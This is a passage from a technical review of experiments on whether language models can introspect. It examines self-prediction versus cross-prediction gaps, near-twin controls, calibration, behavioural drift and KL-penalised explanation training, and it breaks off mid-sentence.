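As before, $s_p$ is the predictor's skill and $d_t$ is the effect of the target's difficulty. The slope $\beta$ measures how much similarity helps prediction, and $\gamma$ is any further advantage when the predictor and target are the same model. Under the resemblance explanation, $\gamma$ is zero.

The Gemma result shows why the skill term must be kept. To estimate it, each relative must also serve as a target, with the other models trained to predict it. This takes a lot of compute, because six models require 36 fine-tuning runs before any repeats. Repeats with different fine-tuning seeds are also necessary because $\gamma$ depends on one self-prediction score per model, and ordinary variation between runs could look like a jump.

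Researchers should choose the similarity measure before they see the predictions. For a self-prediction experiment, the obvious choice is how often the two models' object-level answers agree on prompts that aren't used for scoring. Researchers should calculate this separately for each property, because two models that rarely give the same word may still often agree on the second character of their answers. Similarity of internal states is more relevant when the task is to describe those states.

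Measurement error in the similarity scores can create a false jump. The target's similarity to itself is exactly one, but researchers estimate the other models' similarity to it from a sample of prompts. Random error in those estimates makes the fitted slope too shallow, so the line predicts too low a score at a similarity of one. The target can then score above the line even if resemblance explains its whole advantage. Measuring similarity on more prompts reduces this problem.

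Some positive findings come from comparisons that leave out the models most similar to the target. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* scores an explanation by how much of the possible improvement in a third model's predictions it delivers. Targets' own explanations scored between 1.7 and 4.3 points higher than explanations from other models. The researchers required the other model to have given the same answer as the target to the original question, which removes one obvious difference, but their main comparison only used explainers from outside the target's family. Two unrelated models can give the same answer for different reasons and then answer the next question differently. A model from the target's family might have given the same reasons as the target, so without such models the comparison can't separate self-knowledge from family resemblance.

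### What the fit cannot decide

Even in a complete ladder, only the target has a similarity of one, so the regression has to extrapolate from the relatives' scores. For example, if relatives with similarities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 score 30, 34 and 38, a straight line through these points reaches 40 at a similarity of one. If the target scores 48, the regression estimates a jump of 8 points. But a curve that rises gently up to 0.9 and steeply afterwards fits the same four scores with no jump. No statistical test on these data can distinguish the two fits, because the estimate of $\gamma$ depends entirely on the shape assumed between 0.9 and one.

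The error can also go the other way. If accuracy levels off at high similarity, a straight line predicts too high an accuracy for the target and can hide a real advantage. This may be why Song and colleagues' self-pairs fell slightly below their trend. Their comparison between OLMo versions is more convincing than the regression because it depends little on the shape of the curve.

Testing models more similar to the target narrows the range of similarity over which researchers have to extrapolate, but can never eliminate it. If every weight in a copy of the self-trained model were changed by a billionth, the copy would give almost exactly the same outputs, so it would predict the target almost exactly as well as the target predicts itself. This would be true however the target predicts itself, even if it uses introspection. Accuracy therefore can't jump at a similarity of exactly one, though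 it can rise steeply nearby. The useful question is how much a model can differ from the target before it loses the advantage.

Researchers could measure this by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of a copy, or by taking checkpoints from further and further back in training. The equation for the answer-for-yourself strategy then gives a prediction to test. With the invented values used earlier, a copy that still agrees with the target on 98% of items should lose only 0.9 points of accuracy:

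$$(1 - 0.98) \times (60 - 15) = 0.9$$

If the copy lost 10 points, shared answers would not explain the target's success, and the target would have to be using something more specific to itself. This conclusion holds only if the copy predicts its own behaviour about as well as the target predicts its own. Otherwise, the noise may have damaged the copy's ability to do the task. The calculation is approximate because the items two models agree on are likely to be easier.

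### What a near-twin's success would mean

Researchers disagree about what would follow if a very similar model, such as the previous release or one trained with a different seed, could predict a model's behavior as well as the model itself can.

By Binder and colleagues' criterion, a model's report of a fact about itself does not count as introspection if a near-twin at least as strong reports the same fact. Song and colleagues test for this by requiring a model to predict itself better than another model with nearly identical internal knowledge would. On this reading, if the near-twin does as well, the target had no privileged access.

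But a near-twin, unlike most outside models, has weights that do much the same thing as the target's, as well as records of the target's behaviour. Its success therefore doesn't show that the records alone are enough to predict the target, which is what the cross-trained model was supposed to test. Similarly, an identical twin who had eaten the same meals might make a good guess that you were hungry by noticing their own hunger, but this wouldn't mean that you had learned of your own hunger by watching your behaviour.

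Li and colleagues in effect take this second view. They conclude that privileged access improves explanations, even though two models related to the target scored slightly higher than the target itself on held-out directions, and they use the similarity of internal states to quantify that access. On this view, privileged access is a matter of degree, and one model can have it to another. This fits their results well, but it gives up the idea that a model has a special relation to itself, which is the reason for calling the access privileged.

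Singh and colleagues accept that such results show an advantage but regard it as a by-product of how networks work. Training adapts a model to its own internal representations, so it can use them directly, while any other model first has to translate them. If translation were a large part of the difficulty, we would expect the 70B model to improve after alignment, as it did. They compare self-prediction to sentiment analysis, where a model that labels a film review as negative also reads the label off its internal states, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting about its representation of sentiment.

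Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and a second-order process, which takes a representation of the model's own computation as its input. They expect such a process to use separable circuits and to fail in its own way, for example by attaching badly calibrated confidence to a correct answer. On this view, even if a model predicted its own behavior better than all of its relatives could, that wouldn't show that it introspects, and researchers would have to look inside it.

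In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey partly agrees with them. He attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, but he prefers to call this self-modelling or self-simulation and to reserve "introspection" for access to current internal states. One of his conditions for introspective awareness is that the model internally represents that it is in a certain state before it reports that state. When Llama 70B produces "o" for the second character of "horse", it may have computed the word and then the letter without representing that "horse" is what it would answer. A nearly identical model could do the same, so Lindsey's interpretation is consistent with the results of both Binder and colleagues and Song and colleagues.

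*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* defines introspection as a process that gives information about a model's internal states more reliably than a third party without special knowledge could get it with the same amount of computation or less. By this definition, a model's self-prediction is not introspection if a third party can get equally reliable answers by running a near-twin with no more computation.

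Applied strictly, this definition may exclude much more, because anyone who can ask Llama 70B a hypothetical question can also give it the original prompt, read "horse" and look at the second letter, using about the same amount of computation. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, and it cites the result of Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged self-access. Its own temperature experiment provides little evidence about near-twins, because accuracy was no better than chance whichever model was judging, which left little room for an advantage to appear.

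## Giving both models the same evidence

Binder and colleagues trained both predictors on the same set of about 30,000 records, but the two may still have had different evidence about the target. The outsider may need more examples than the target does. The target may have learned about itself before the experiment, or text that the outsider never saw may have shaped the target's answers. The outsider's questions also refer to "your response" when the correct answer describes the target's response.

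### Adding more examples

To see whether the outsider simply needed more data, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on different numbers of records and measured its accuracy, in per cent:

| Training records | Target: Llama 70B | Target: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.8 | 34.0 |
| 5,000 | 34.7 | 34.2 |
| 10,000 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| 20,000 | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| 30,000 | 35.1 | 36.2 |
| Target predicting itself, 30,000 | 48.5 | 49.6 |

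GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levels off at about 35.2% after 10,000 records, and at predicting GPT-4 it levels off at 36.2% after 20,000. Even if its accuracy on GPT-4 kept rising at the average rate of 2.2 points per thirtyfold increase in data, GPT-4o would need about a billion times more records to close the remaining 13.4-point gap.

So more records of the same kind won't close the gap, but other kinds might. The existing records each give a single property of an answer, often just a letter, and all come from six tasks. GPT-4o may learn little about which animal Llama would name from seeing it continue lists of countries, however many it sees. Researchers could give it Llama's full answers, or records from many more tasks. But the difference between training and test tasks can't fully explain the gap, because every model except GPT-3.5 also had an advantage on new prompts from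 the training tasks.

The untuned learning rate may also have caused GPT-4o's performance to level off below what the records could support. Repeating the largest run with several learning rates would test this.

With about 30,000 records, GPT-4o predicts Llama with 35.1% accuracy in the scaling test but 31.8% in the main comparison, and Binder and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two analyses may have used different training runs, settings or test items. The researchers may also have trained GPT-4o on Llama's behaviour from before Llama's self-prediction training, then scored it on Llama's behaviour afterwards. The labels on two appendix figures suggest this, because they describe the GPT-4o that predicts GPT-4 as trained on the self-trained GPT-4, but the GPT-4o that predicts Llama as trained on plain "Llama70B". This mismatch would explain little of the difference, however,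 because the same appendix shows that this GPT-4o matched the old and the new Llama equally often, 32% of the time.

With the higher figure, Llama's self-prediction advantage falls from 16.7 to 13.4 points, and the two-directional estimate falls from 14.75 to 13.1. The main result still holds, but the unexplained difference of 3.3 points is four times GPT-3.5's advantage, so researchers shouldn't rely heavily on small gaps without repeating the training.

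### Learning faster or ending higher

A target might learn to predict itself from fewer examples than an outsider needs, without ending up more accurate. The gap in accuracy would then shrink as the data increased. If the target has information that the outsider can't get from the records, the gap should remain.

In their work on describing the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues varied the amount of training data for both the target and Qwen3-8B. With 0.8% of the data, or 1,024 features per layer, Llama had already reached between 71% and 89% of its final score, depending on the test. Qwen had reached between 24% and 66%. Multiplying these shares by the final scores gives approximate scores for the small dataset:

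| Test | Llama, 0.8% of data | Qwen, 0.8% of data | Llama, all data | Qwen, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out directions | 54 | 25 | 76.2 | 70.3 |
| Whole internal states | 44 | 10 | 49.7 | 21.1 |
| Differences between internal states | 26 | 8 | 32.0 | 12.3 |

On held-out directions, Llama's lead shrinks from about 29 points to 5.9, so most of its early advantage came from learning faster. On whole internal states, the lead shrinks only from about 34 points to 28.6, and on differences between the internal states for two similar prompts, it doesn't shrink. Neither explainer was trained on whole states or differences, so training Qwen on more data of the original kind may not close the gap on either.

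The same experiment also shows that a low plateau doesn't prove the training data lacked the necessary information. Li and colleagues included a simple lookup method, which finds the most similar direction in the training data and copies its description. It scored 38.9 on whole internal states, compared with Qwen's 21.1, so the training data supported a much higher score than Qwen reached.

Binder and colleagues published a scaling curve only for cross-prediction, with a single point for self-prediction at 30,000 records, so their figure doesn't show how quickly Llama learned to predict itself. A better test would plot both curves and extend them until both are flat. This would also help in interpreting null results, since on a broad task the self-trained model may need more data before any advantage appears.

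### What the target knew beforehand

A target may start the experiment with knowledge of its own behaviour, for example if its developers had trained it on answers written by earlier versions of itself. Binder and colleagues looked for such knowledge by testing the models before any fine-tuning. Only GPT-4o did better than the most-common-answer baseline, and only slightly. They also compared each model's predictions with the behaviour of the other models. Over all tasks and properties, the predictions matched the behaviour this often, in per cent:

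| Untrained predictor | GPT-4o | Llama 70B | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 70B | 24 | 30 | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 18 | 22 | 18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 16 |

Llama's predictions fit its own behaviour best, GPT-3.5's fit its own behaviour worst, and GPT-4o's fit all four models almost equally well. For Llama and GPT-4o, the two-directional formula gives an advantage of 3.5 points before training and 14.75 points afterwards.

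These figures probably understate what the models knew, because the untrained models often refused to answer, and a refusal counts as wrong whichever model's behaviour the researchers compare it with. If both models refused half of the questions, their advantage on the questions they answered would be about 7 points.

A model may also have stored a fact about itself that it can't yet report in the required format. Fine-tuning could then raise its accuracy sharply by teaching it to retrieve the fact, without teaching it anything new about itself. Binder and colleagues point out that self-training improved accuracy much more than cross-training did, but we would also expect this if only the target had stored facts to retrieve.

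Researchers could measure prior knowledge more fairly by first teaching the model the format without showing it records of its own behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o in much this way for another purpose, using similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt. On a separate test in which a model predicts its own tokens, this version scored 0.26, the same as the untrained GPT-4o, while the self-trained GPT-4o scored 0.41. So familiarity with this type of task doesn't explain the improvement, although retrieval of stored facts still could.

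Stored facts are a more plausible explanation for some properties than for others. A model could have learned from text that chatbots tend to avoid ruthless business decisions, and even before self-prediction training, GPT-4o was right 78.0% of the time about whether its choice would fit an ethical description. It's hard to see what text could have taught GPT-4o the second character of its answer to a prompt it had never seen. It predicted that character correctly only 19.0% of the time before self-prediction training and 49.8% of the time afterward.

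Another way to exclude prior knowledge is to give the target a new behaviour just before the test. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to have randomly chosen preferences and then asked the models to report them. Models without this fine-tuning couldn't predict the preferences, and their reports correlated with the real values at only 0.10 and −0.01. But fine-tuning might have stored a description of the new preferences as well as the preferences themselves. The model could then report them from that description without observing how it makes a choice.

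### Different pretraining

A target's training data would help it predict its own answers even if none of it were about the target. One of Binder and colleagues' prompts is the start of a Wikipedia sentence, "Early in 1931, the", which the target in their example continues with "Kingdom of Nejd". A predictor trained on the same pages as the target is more likely to predict this continuation. A predictor that wasn't trained on them can't make up for the gap by training on the target's completions of other sentences, so this difference in training data could produce a plateau in the scaling test.

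The control is a cross-trained model with nearly the same pretraining as the target. Li and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3 8B comes close to this. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama 3.1 had further training on long texts and on languages other than English. Llama 3 described Llama 3.1's features as well as Llama 3.1 did, so the extra training doesn't seem to have given Llama 3.1 an advantage. Qwen3-8B scored lower, but it was trained on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and has 36 layers to Llama's 32, so the lower scores could come from its data, its architecture or both.

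Cross-training the OLMo versions that share their pretraining data would be a cleaner test. If each version still predicted itself better than the others could, differences in pretraining data couldn't be the reason. If the advantage disappeared, the cause could be either the shared knowledge or the resemblance between models pretrained on the same data.

### Who "you" refers to

In the preprint, Binder and colleagues addressed the use of "you" for another model only in a footnote. They assumed the wording wouldn't matter after enough fine-tuning examples. The ICLR version replaced the footnote with an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to predict GPT-4 from questions about "another model". GPT-4o was 35.7% accurate, compared with 34.9% when the questions said "you". GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy.

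The wording therefore explains little of the gap for this pair of models. But other results in the same paper show that cross-trained models do, to a large extent, predict their own behaviour instead of the target's. After training on Llama's records, GPT-4o's predictions matched Llama's behaviour 32% of the time and GPT-4o's own behaviour 42% of the time. All nine cross-trained models in the paper predicted their own behaviour better than the self-trained target's, by 8 to 15 points.

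*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar effect in models that learn to explain behaviour. A model trained on explanations of a similar model's predictions often gave explanations that fit its own current behaviour better. This happened only when the explanations in the training data stayed close enough to the model's own behaviour throughout training.

The pronoun might contribute to this pattern, but the model may also have learned to answer for itself because this was an easy way to get many of the training examples right. Researchers could separate these explanations by checking how often the predictions of the GPT-4o trained on questions about "another model" match its own behaviour. If they matched much less often than those of the version trained with "you", the pronoun had been leading the model to predict its own behaviour.

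Binder and colleagues changed the wording only for the cross-trained model, so the self-trained model still had the advantage of a correct pronoun. They did not test a condition that used the third person for both predictors. For example, the question could be "Suppose Model X were asked the following. What would be the second character of its response?" The name should be arbitrary, because a real name such as "Llama" could lead one predictor to draw on training data about that model.

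If the self-trained model lost most of its lead in this condition, the word "you" had helped it or hurt the outsider, and the original comparison overstated the advantage. If it kept its lead, its success wouldn't depend on being told that it is the target. It could have learned from the records alone that its own answers usually fit Model X. That would still meet Binder and colleagues' criterion for introspection, but it would be weaker evidence that the model knows whose behaviour it is predicting.

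### Calibration as a check

The labels in self-prediction training contain only the target's most likely answer. If the target answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the label for the second character is "a", as it would be if the target always answered "cat". The labels give no direct information about how often the target gives other answers, so a predictor that predicts "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30% must be getting those probabilities from somewhere else.

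Binder and colleagues tested this on 1,000 held-out prompts. They sampled each prompt and its hypothetical question 20 times at temperature 1, and grouped the possible values of the property into bins by how often the target produced them. If $\bar p_b$ is the average actual probability in bin $b$, $\bar q_b$ is the average predicted probability, and there are $B$ bins, the mean absolute deviation is

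$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \left|\bar p_b - \bar q_b\right|$$

Lower values mean better calibration. In percentage points, the errors were:

| Model and property | Untrained | Cross-trained | Self-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, first word | 23.4 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama 70B, second character | 23.0 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| Llama 70B, ethical stance | 24.8 | 19.5 | 25.3 |
| Llama 70B, among options | 14.0 | 17.0 | 12.9 |
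| GPT-4o, first word | 20.6 | 22.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o, second character | 18.3 | 20.9 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o, ethical stance | 45.6 | 42.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o, among options | 26.4 | 18.0 | 11.9 |

Self-training greatly reduced the error for the first word and, for Llama, the second character. It helped GPT-4o on all four properties. But it barely helped Llama predict whether an answer falls within a set of options, and the self-trained Llama did worse than the cross-trained model on ethical stance.

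This measure can understate a predictor's error because errors on different prompts can cancel within a bin. Suppose the target produces "a" 70% of the time on each of two prompts in the same bin, and a predictor predicts 100% for one and 40% for the other. The predictor is wrong by 30 points on each prompt, but its average prediction is 70%, so the error for the bin is zero. Researchers should also report the average absolute error on individual prompts.

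Binder and colleagues find it notable that the self-trained models are also well calibrated on the target's second and third most likely answers. For the second character, the errors on these answers were 3.4 to 4.5 points, compared with 12.3 for Llama's most likely answer and 22.1 for GPT-4o's. But less likely answers usually have low probabilities, which leave less room for error. If the target gives an answer 4% of the time, a predictor that never predicts it is wrong by only 4 points.

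Even so, the calibration results are hard to explain if the self-trained model had only memorised the target's most common answers, whether from the experiment's records or from earlier training. A predictor could roughly estimate the probabilities from its own uncertainty, since prompts with many plausible answers are harder to predict and more likely to get varied answers from the target. But cross-trained models could do this too, and for the first word and second character they were hardly better calibrated than untrained models, and sometimes worse.

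Resemblance is still a good explanation for why Llama is better calibrated on itself than GPT-4o is. A model can answer the quoted prompt itself and use its own probabilities as its prediction, and these are the right probabilities when the model is the target. GPT-4o could use the same process and be badly calibrated on Llama because it would choose different animals. A near-twin of Llama should be almost as well calibrated on Llama as Llama itself.

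Researchers could also train both predictors on the target's actual probabilities instead of only its most likely answer. If the cross-trained model then became as well calibrated as the self-trained one, its earlier errors would have come from not having those probabilities to learn from.

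## Fixing which behaviour is being predicted

Self-prediction training changes some of a model's ordinary answers, so there are two possible targets for prediction. One is the set of answers the researchers recorded before training. The other is the model's re-elicited behaviour, meaning the answers it gives when they repeat the same prompts after training. A prediction can match one target but not the other.

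*Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) notes that ordinary fine-tuning sets no limit on this behavioural drift. In its experiments, training a chat model on questions and answers with no reasoning in between caused more and more drift and made the model worse at reasoning. Self-prediction data usually has this form because researchers forbid chain-of-thought.

### Which answers to train and test on

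Call the answers from before self-prediction training the old answers, and the re-elicited ones the new answers. The self-trained model has to learn from old answers, since the new ones don't exist until its training is over. The researchers still have to choose which answers the cross-trained model learns from and which answers they use to score both predictors. Each combination biases the self-prediction advantage in its own way:

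| Cross-trained model learns from | Both models are scored on | Likely bias in the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | Old answers | Too small: the self-trained model loses points if it predicts what it does now |
| Old answers | New answers | Too large: only the self-trained model has a way to follow the change |
| New answers | New answers | Too small: only the cross-trained model has learned from up-to-date answers |
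| New answers | Old answers | Too large: only the self-trained model has learned from the answers used for scoring |

Suppose training changes the property on 10% of items. A cross-trained model that learned from the old answers correctly predicts 50% of the unchanged items and, by luck, 20% of the changed ones, so it scores 47% on the new answers. A self-trained model that follows its own changes might score 50% on both groups, and therefore 50% overall. The 3-point gap would disappear if the cross-trained model had learned the new answers as well as it learned the old ones.

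The amount of drift limits how much the choice of test answers can matter. If the property changed on a share $d$ of the items, a given set of predictions gets the same result on all the other items, so

$$|A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}}| \le d$$

If the property changes on a fraction $d$ of the items, the gap between the two predictors can change by up to $2d$, because the self-trained model may fit the new answers on those items while the cross-trained model fits the old ones. GPT-3.5's 0.8-point advantage could therefore come entirely from changes to 0.4% of the items. The property would have to change on more than 8% of the items to account for Llama 70B's 16.7-point advantage.

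Binder and colleagues use new answers for both purposes. They expect this to give the cross-trained model a slight advantage, so drift should make their reported gaps too small. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama 70B may be an exception, because GPT-4o may have learned from Llama's old answers, which would give Llama the advantage instead.

Li and colleagues fine-tune only the explainer and keep the original model as the target, so the answers being explained always come from the model before fine-tuning. They concede that this isn't strictly self-explanation, because the explainer's own outputs change during training, but they think explaining the original model is more useful than strict self-consistency. After training, their "self-explaining" model is a fine-tuned copy of the target. Any harm from drift would lower that model's score, so drift is unlikely to have created the advantages they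 report.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) scores self-reports against the model's behaviour. The researchers train a model to make choices on behalf of people with randomly generated preferences, then ask it to state those preferences as numbers, without training it on such reports. Because training may instil the intended preferences imperfectly, they measure how closely the choices follow the intended preferences separately from how closely the reports fit the choices. A model that stated the intended preferences perfectly but chose differently would score poorly on self-report.

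### Changing the behaviour on purpose

Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's self-predictions change when its behaviour does. A model that only stored a description of its behaviour during self-prediction training would keep giving that description after its behaviour changed. If it instead works out its own answer each time, its predictions should change too, without any new training on hypothetical questions.

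The researchers fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts, with no hypothetical questions among them. They used another model's answers instead of random ones so that GPT-4o's new behaviour would still be sensible and about as complex as before. GPT-4o didn't have to copy Claude exactly, as long as its behaviour changed on prompts outside the 1,000. In the paper's example, Claude continues one list of countries with "Korea". After training, GPT-4o continues a different list with "China" instead of "Somalia", so the correct answer to a hypothetical question about the second character changes from "o" to "h".

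On held-out prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The pattern held across several properties and datasets. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones. At least 42.9% of GPT-4o's predictions matched neither behaviour, so it was far from reliable on these items.

The experiment makes it much less likely that the self-trained model is retrieving stored facts about itself. Neither GPT-4o's pretraining data nor its self-prediction records could have included the fact that it would later answer "China". The 1,000 Claude answers might have given some indication, however, and Binder and colleagues didn't include a cross-trained model to check. They argue that another model trained on the same data would be unlikely to change its behaviour in the same way. This is plausible, but they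 could test it by taking the Llama 70B that had learned to predict GPT-4o, fine-tuning it on the same Claude answers, and asking it to predict the changed GPT-4o. If Llama's predictions also moved towards the new behaviour, the Claude answers alone would explain part of the result. Training another copy of Llama on records of the new behaviour would show how well a different model can predict that behaviour from direct evidence.

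Resemblance could also explain the result. If GPT-4o predicts its answer to a question by answering the question itself, changing its answers also changes its predictions. A very similar model that had received the same training might predict the new behaviour just as well.

The amount of training matters too. Binder and colleagues noticed that models trained on more Claude answers lost their ability to predict themselves, probably because they forgot a recently learned skill. Early tests suggested that mixing in self-prediction examples reduced this problem, but the researchers left them out to keep the experiment simple. If a model fails to predict its new behaviour after heavy training, researchers should check whether it can still answer hypothetical questions about behaviour that hasn't changed. If it can't, the failure is poor evidence against privileged access.

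### Drift in four models

*Strangers to Themselves* reports how much self-prediction training changed the behaviour of four models. The researchers used yes/no questions from 151 categories. Answering "yes" affirms a certain behaviour in some questions, and answering "no" affirms it in others. A model's acquiescence gap is how much more often it affirms the behaviour when "yes" is the affirming answer. If a model affirms the behaviour 80% of the time when that means answering "yes" and 60% of the time when it means answering "no", its gap is 0.2. The researchers chose this measure because it varies between models and one model's behaviour reveals little about another's gap.

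Each model was fine-tuned on how often it answered "yes" to groups of sample questions, then tested on how well it predicted its own acquiescence gap in 40 held-out categories. The scores below are correlations, which measurement noise limits to about 0.98. Drift is the size of the change in the model's actual gap.

| Model | Before training, fit to own behaviour | After training, fit to old behaviour | After training, fit to new behaviour | Drift |
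|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.463 | 0.736 | 0.934 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.762 | 0.949 | 0.851 | 0.117 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.761 | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.051 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.173 | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.042 |

Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour much better than its old behaviour, although the researchers write that Llama drifted most and that, after training, it partly describes the model it used to be. They measured its new behaviour on a subsample of only 100 items, and they point out that the extra noise probably makes 0.934 an underestimate. Only Qwen's predictions clearly fit its old behaviour better.

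In these four models, more drift meant a larger difference between the two fits, but it didn't determine which fit was better. The difference was 0.198 for Llama, 0.098 for Qwen and less than 0.01 for Gemma and DeepSeek. With so few models this may be a coincidence, but we expect the choice of target to matter more when behaviour has drifted more.

Correlations can also hide drift. If a model's gap rose by 0.2 in every category, predictions that described its old behaviour perfectly would still have a perfect correlation with its new behaviour, even though each was wrong by 0.2. Researchers should report the average error as well.

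Llama's predictions may fit its new behaviour closely because the behaviour moved towards the predictions, rather than the other way round. A model that learns to say it would answer "yes" to 83 out of 100 questions of some kind might start answering "yes" to them more often. Llama's behaviour may also have become easier to predict, which requires a separate control. Changing behaviour with other data, as Binder and colleagues did with Claude's answers, makes the direction of influence clearer.

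*Strangers to Themselves* calls the underlying difficulty a fixed-point problem. Let $G(M)$ be the model that results from training the original model $M_0$ on records of the behaviour of a model $M$. The usual experiment produces $G(M_0)$, which has learned from the behaviour of $M_0$ but may behave differently. Training $M_0$ on the behaviour of $G(M_0)$ produces $G(G(M_0))$, which may behave differently again. The labels are up to date only when the process reaches a model $M^*$ for which

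$$M^* = G(M^*)$$

Nothing guarantees that repeated training will get there. The researchers ran one round, after which Gemma was already close.

### Holding the behaviour in place

Researchers can also try to stop the behaviour from moving in the first place. A common method is to add a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

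$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives to output $y$, and $Q(y)$ is the probability after training. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. Take the model that answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If training changes these figures to 50%, 40% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.023. If it changes them to 10%, 30% and 60%, the divergence is 0.90.

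Guo and colleagues used such a penalty when they trained models to say how their answers would change if the researchers removed a cue from the prompt. They minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,e)}\big[-\log p_M(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_M(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term trains the model to give the explanation $e$ when asked a question $q$ about its behaviour. This explanation describes the original model $M_0$. The second term penalises changes in the model's answers to ordinary prompts $x$. The penalty's strength is $\lambda$, and when $\lambda$ is zero, the method is ordinary fine-tuning.

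They trained their main model, Qwen3-8B, separately on three tasks. In one, it answers multiple-choice questions that contain a hint. In another, it judges people's conduct in Reddit posts, with or without a system prompt (a standing instruction) telling it to do so. In the third, it decides whether to refuse a request after reading a description of the user's role.

With $\lambda = 1$, the model's explanations fit its current behaviour better than its original behaviour, even though all the training explanations described the original. On the multiple-choice task, about 88% of explanations matched the current behaviour and 78.5% matched the original. This difference comes entirely from items on which the two behaviours require different explanations. On those items, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on the multiple-choice task, 82% on the Reddit task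 and 63% on the refusal task. The multiple-choice result also held for four other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B.

Without the penalty, explanations fit the model's original behaviour better than its current behaviour. The model also drifted much further. By the end of training on the multiple-choice task, its answers with and without the hint both matched the original model's on only about 54% of items, compared with 86% with the penalty. A small penalty was enough to make explanations fit current behaviour better, which they did at every $\lambda$ from about 0.005 upwards.

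Guo and colleagues also trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the penalised model's answers and explanations, which in effect made it a cross-trained near-twin with up-to-date labels. The copy's explanations matched the penalised model's behaviour 78.5% of the time, about 10 points less than the penalised model's own explanations did. The copy may have been describing its own behaviour, so this gap doesn't necessarily show that the penalised model has an advantage that even a near-twin lacks. If the copy was 88% accurate about its own behaviour and agreed with the penalised model on 86% of items, those items alone would give it a score of about 76%, and a few chance matches could supply the rest. Its explanations did fit its own behaviour better than they fit the penalised model's, which is consistent with this account.

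### When explanations follow current behaviour

Guo and colleagues attribute this effect to the training explanations staying close to the model's behaviour. To find out how close they must be, the researchers regenerated the multiple-choice labels at every training step. A chosen share of the labels agreed with the model's behaviour at that step, and the rest were random alternatives. When at least 70% agreed, explanations fit current behaviour better than original behaviour. At 60% or less, both fits dropped sharply. The model's behaviour matched the original about half the time regardless of this share, so closeness to the labels seems to matter more than closeness to the original model.

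The threshold of about 0.7 probably doesn't apply generally. The researchers used five times their usual learning rate in this test because noisy labels did little harm at the usual rate. In another test, they trained Qwen on explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, which agreed with explanations of Qwen's behaviour on only 53% of examples. The trained Qwen's explanations still fit its own behaviour better than they fit Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

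The paper also contains evidence against this explanation. Higher learning rates made the model drift further from the behaviour in its labels, but they also widened the margin by which its explanations matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. The researchers leave this as an open problem. The effect also depended on the rank of the LoRA correction. It was absent at ranks up to 80, appeared at 96, and grew stronger up to 256. The low ranks caused less drift than full fine-tuning, so excessive drift can't explain why the effect was missing there.

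Binder and colleagues trained Llama 70B at rank 32, and *Would this change your answer?* uses rank 64. If the finding about rank also holds for these tasks and models, the self-trained models in both studies may have learned to describe their old behaviour more than their new. Scoring them on their new answers would then understate how much they had learned.

### Explaining newly learned behaviour

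In an experiment similar to Binder and colleagues' one with Claude's answers, Guo and colleagues also used additional data to change the model's behaviour while they trained it to explain itself. They trained Qwen to give particular answers to nonsense multiple-choice questions, such as how to label a "sorvian crystal specimen", but trained it to explain its answers only on ordinary questions. It then explained its behaviour correctly on 90.5% of the nonsense questions from training and 79.8% of new ones. A model without the nonsense training predicted this model's behaviour only at chance level.

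The 90.5% is weak evidence of privileged access, because any model trained on the same questions would know the answers. The 79.8% is stronger evidence. The new questions have no right answer, and the model usually follows the hint when there is one, so it has to predict the nearly random choice it would make without the hint. It can't have learned that choice from its nonsense training. However, a nearly identical model with the same training might still make many of the same choices, and the researchers didn't test one.

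They repeated the experiment with more realistic data: chatbot conversations, empathetic replies that make models more sycophantic, ordinary web text and blunt refusals of harmful requests. All four datasets changed the model's behaviour, and each time its explanations fit its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. These explanations also fit the current behaviour better than those of a model that had received the explanation training but not the additional data.

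This last comparison adds an outside predictor, which Binder and colleagues' experiment lacked. But the predictor learned only from old answers and was scored on new ones, which favours the model explaining itself. Training the predictor on records of the new behaviour would be a fairer test.

### Do answers and explanations share a mechanism?

If a model predicts its behaviour by running its ordinary process for answering, a change inside the model that alters its answer should alter its explanation too. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. They paired multiple-choice prompts that had the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one prompt but not to the other. They copied the state at one layer and token from the source prompt's run into the target prompt's run, and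 measured

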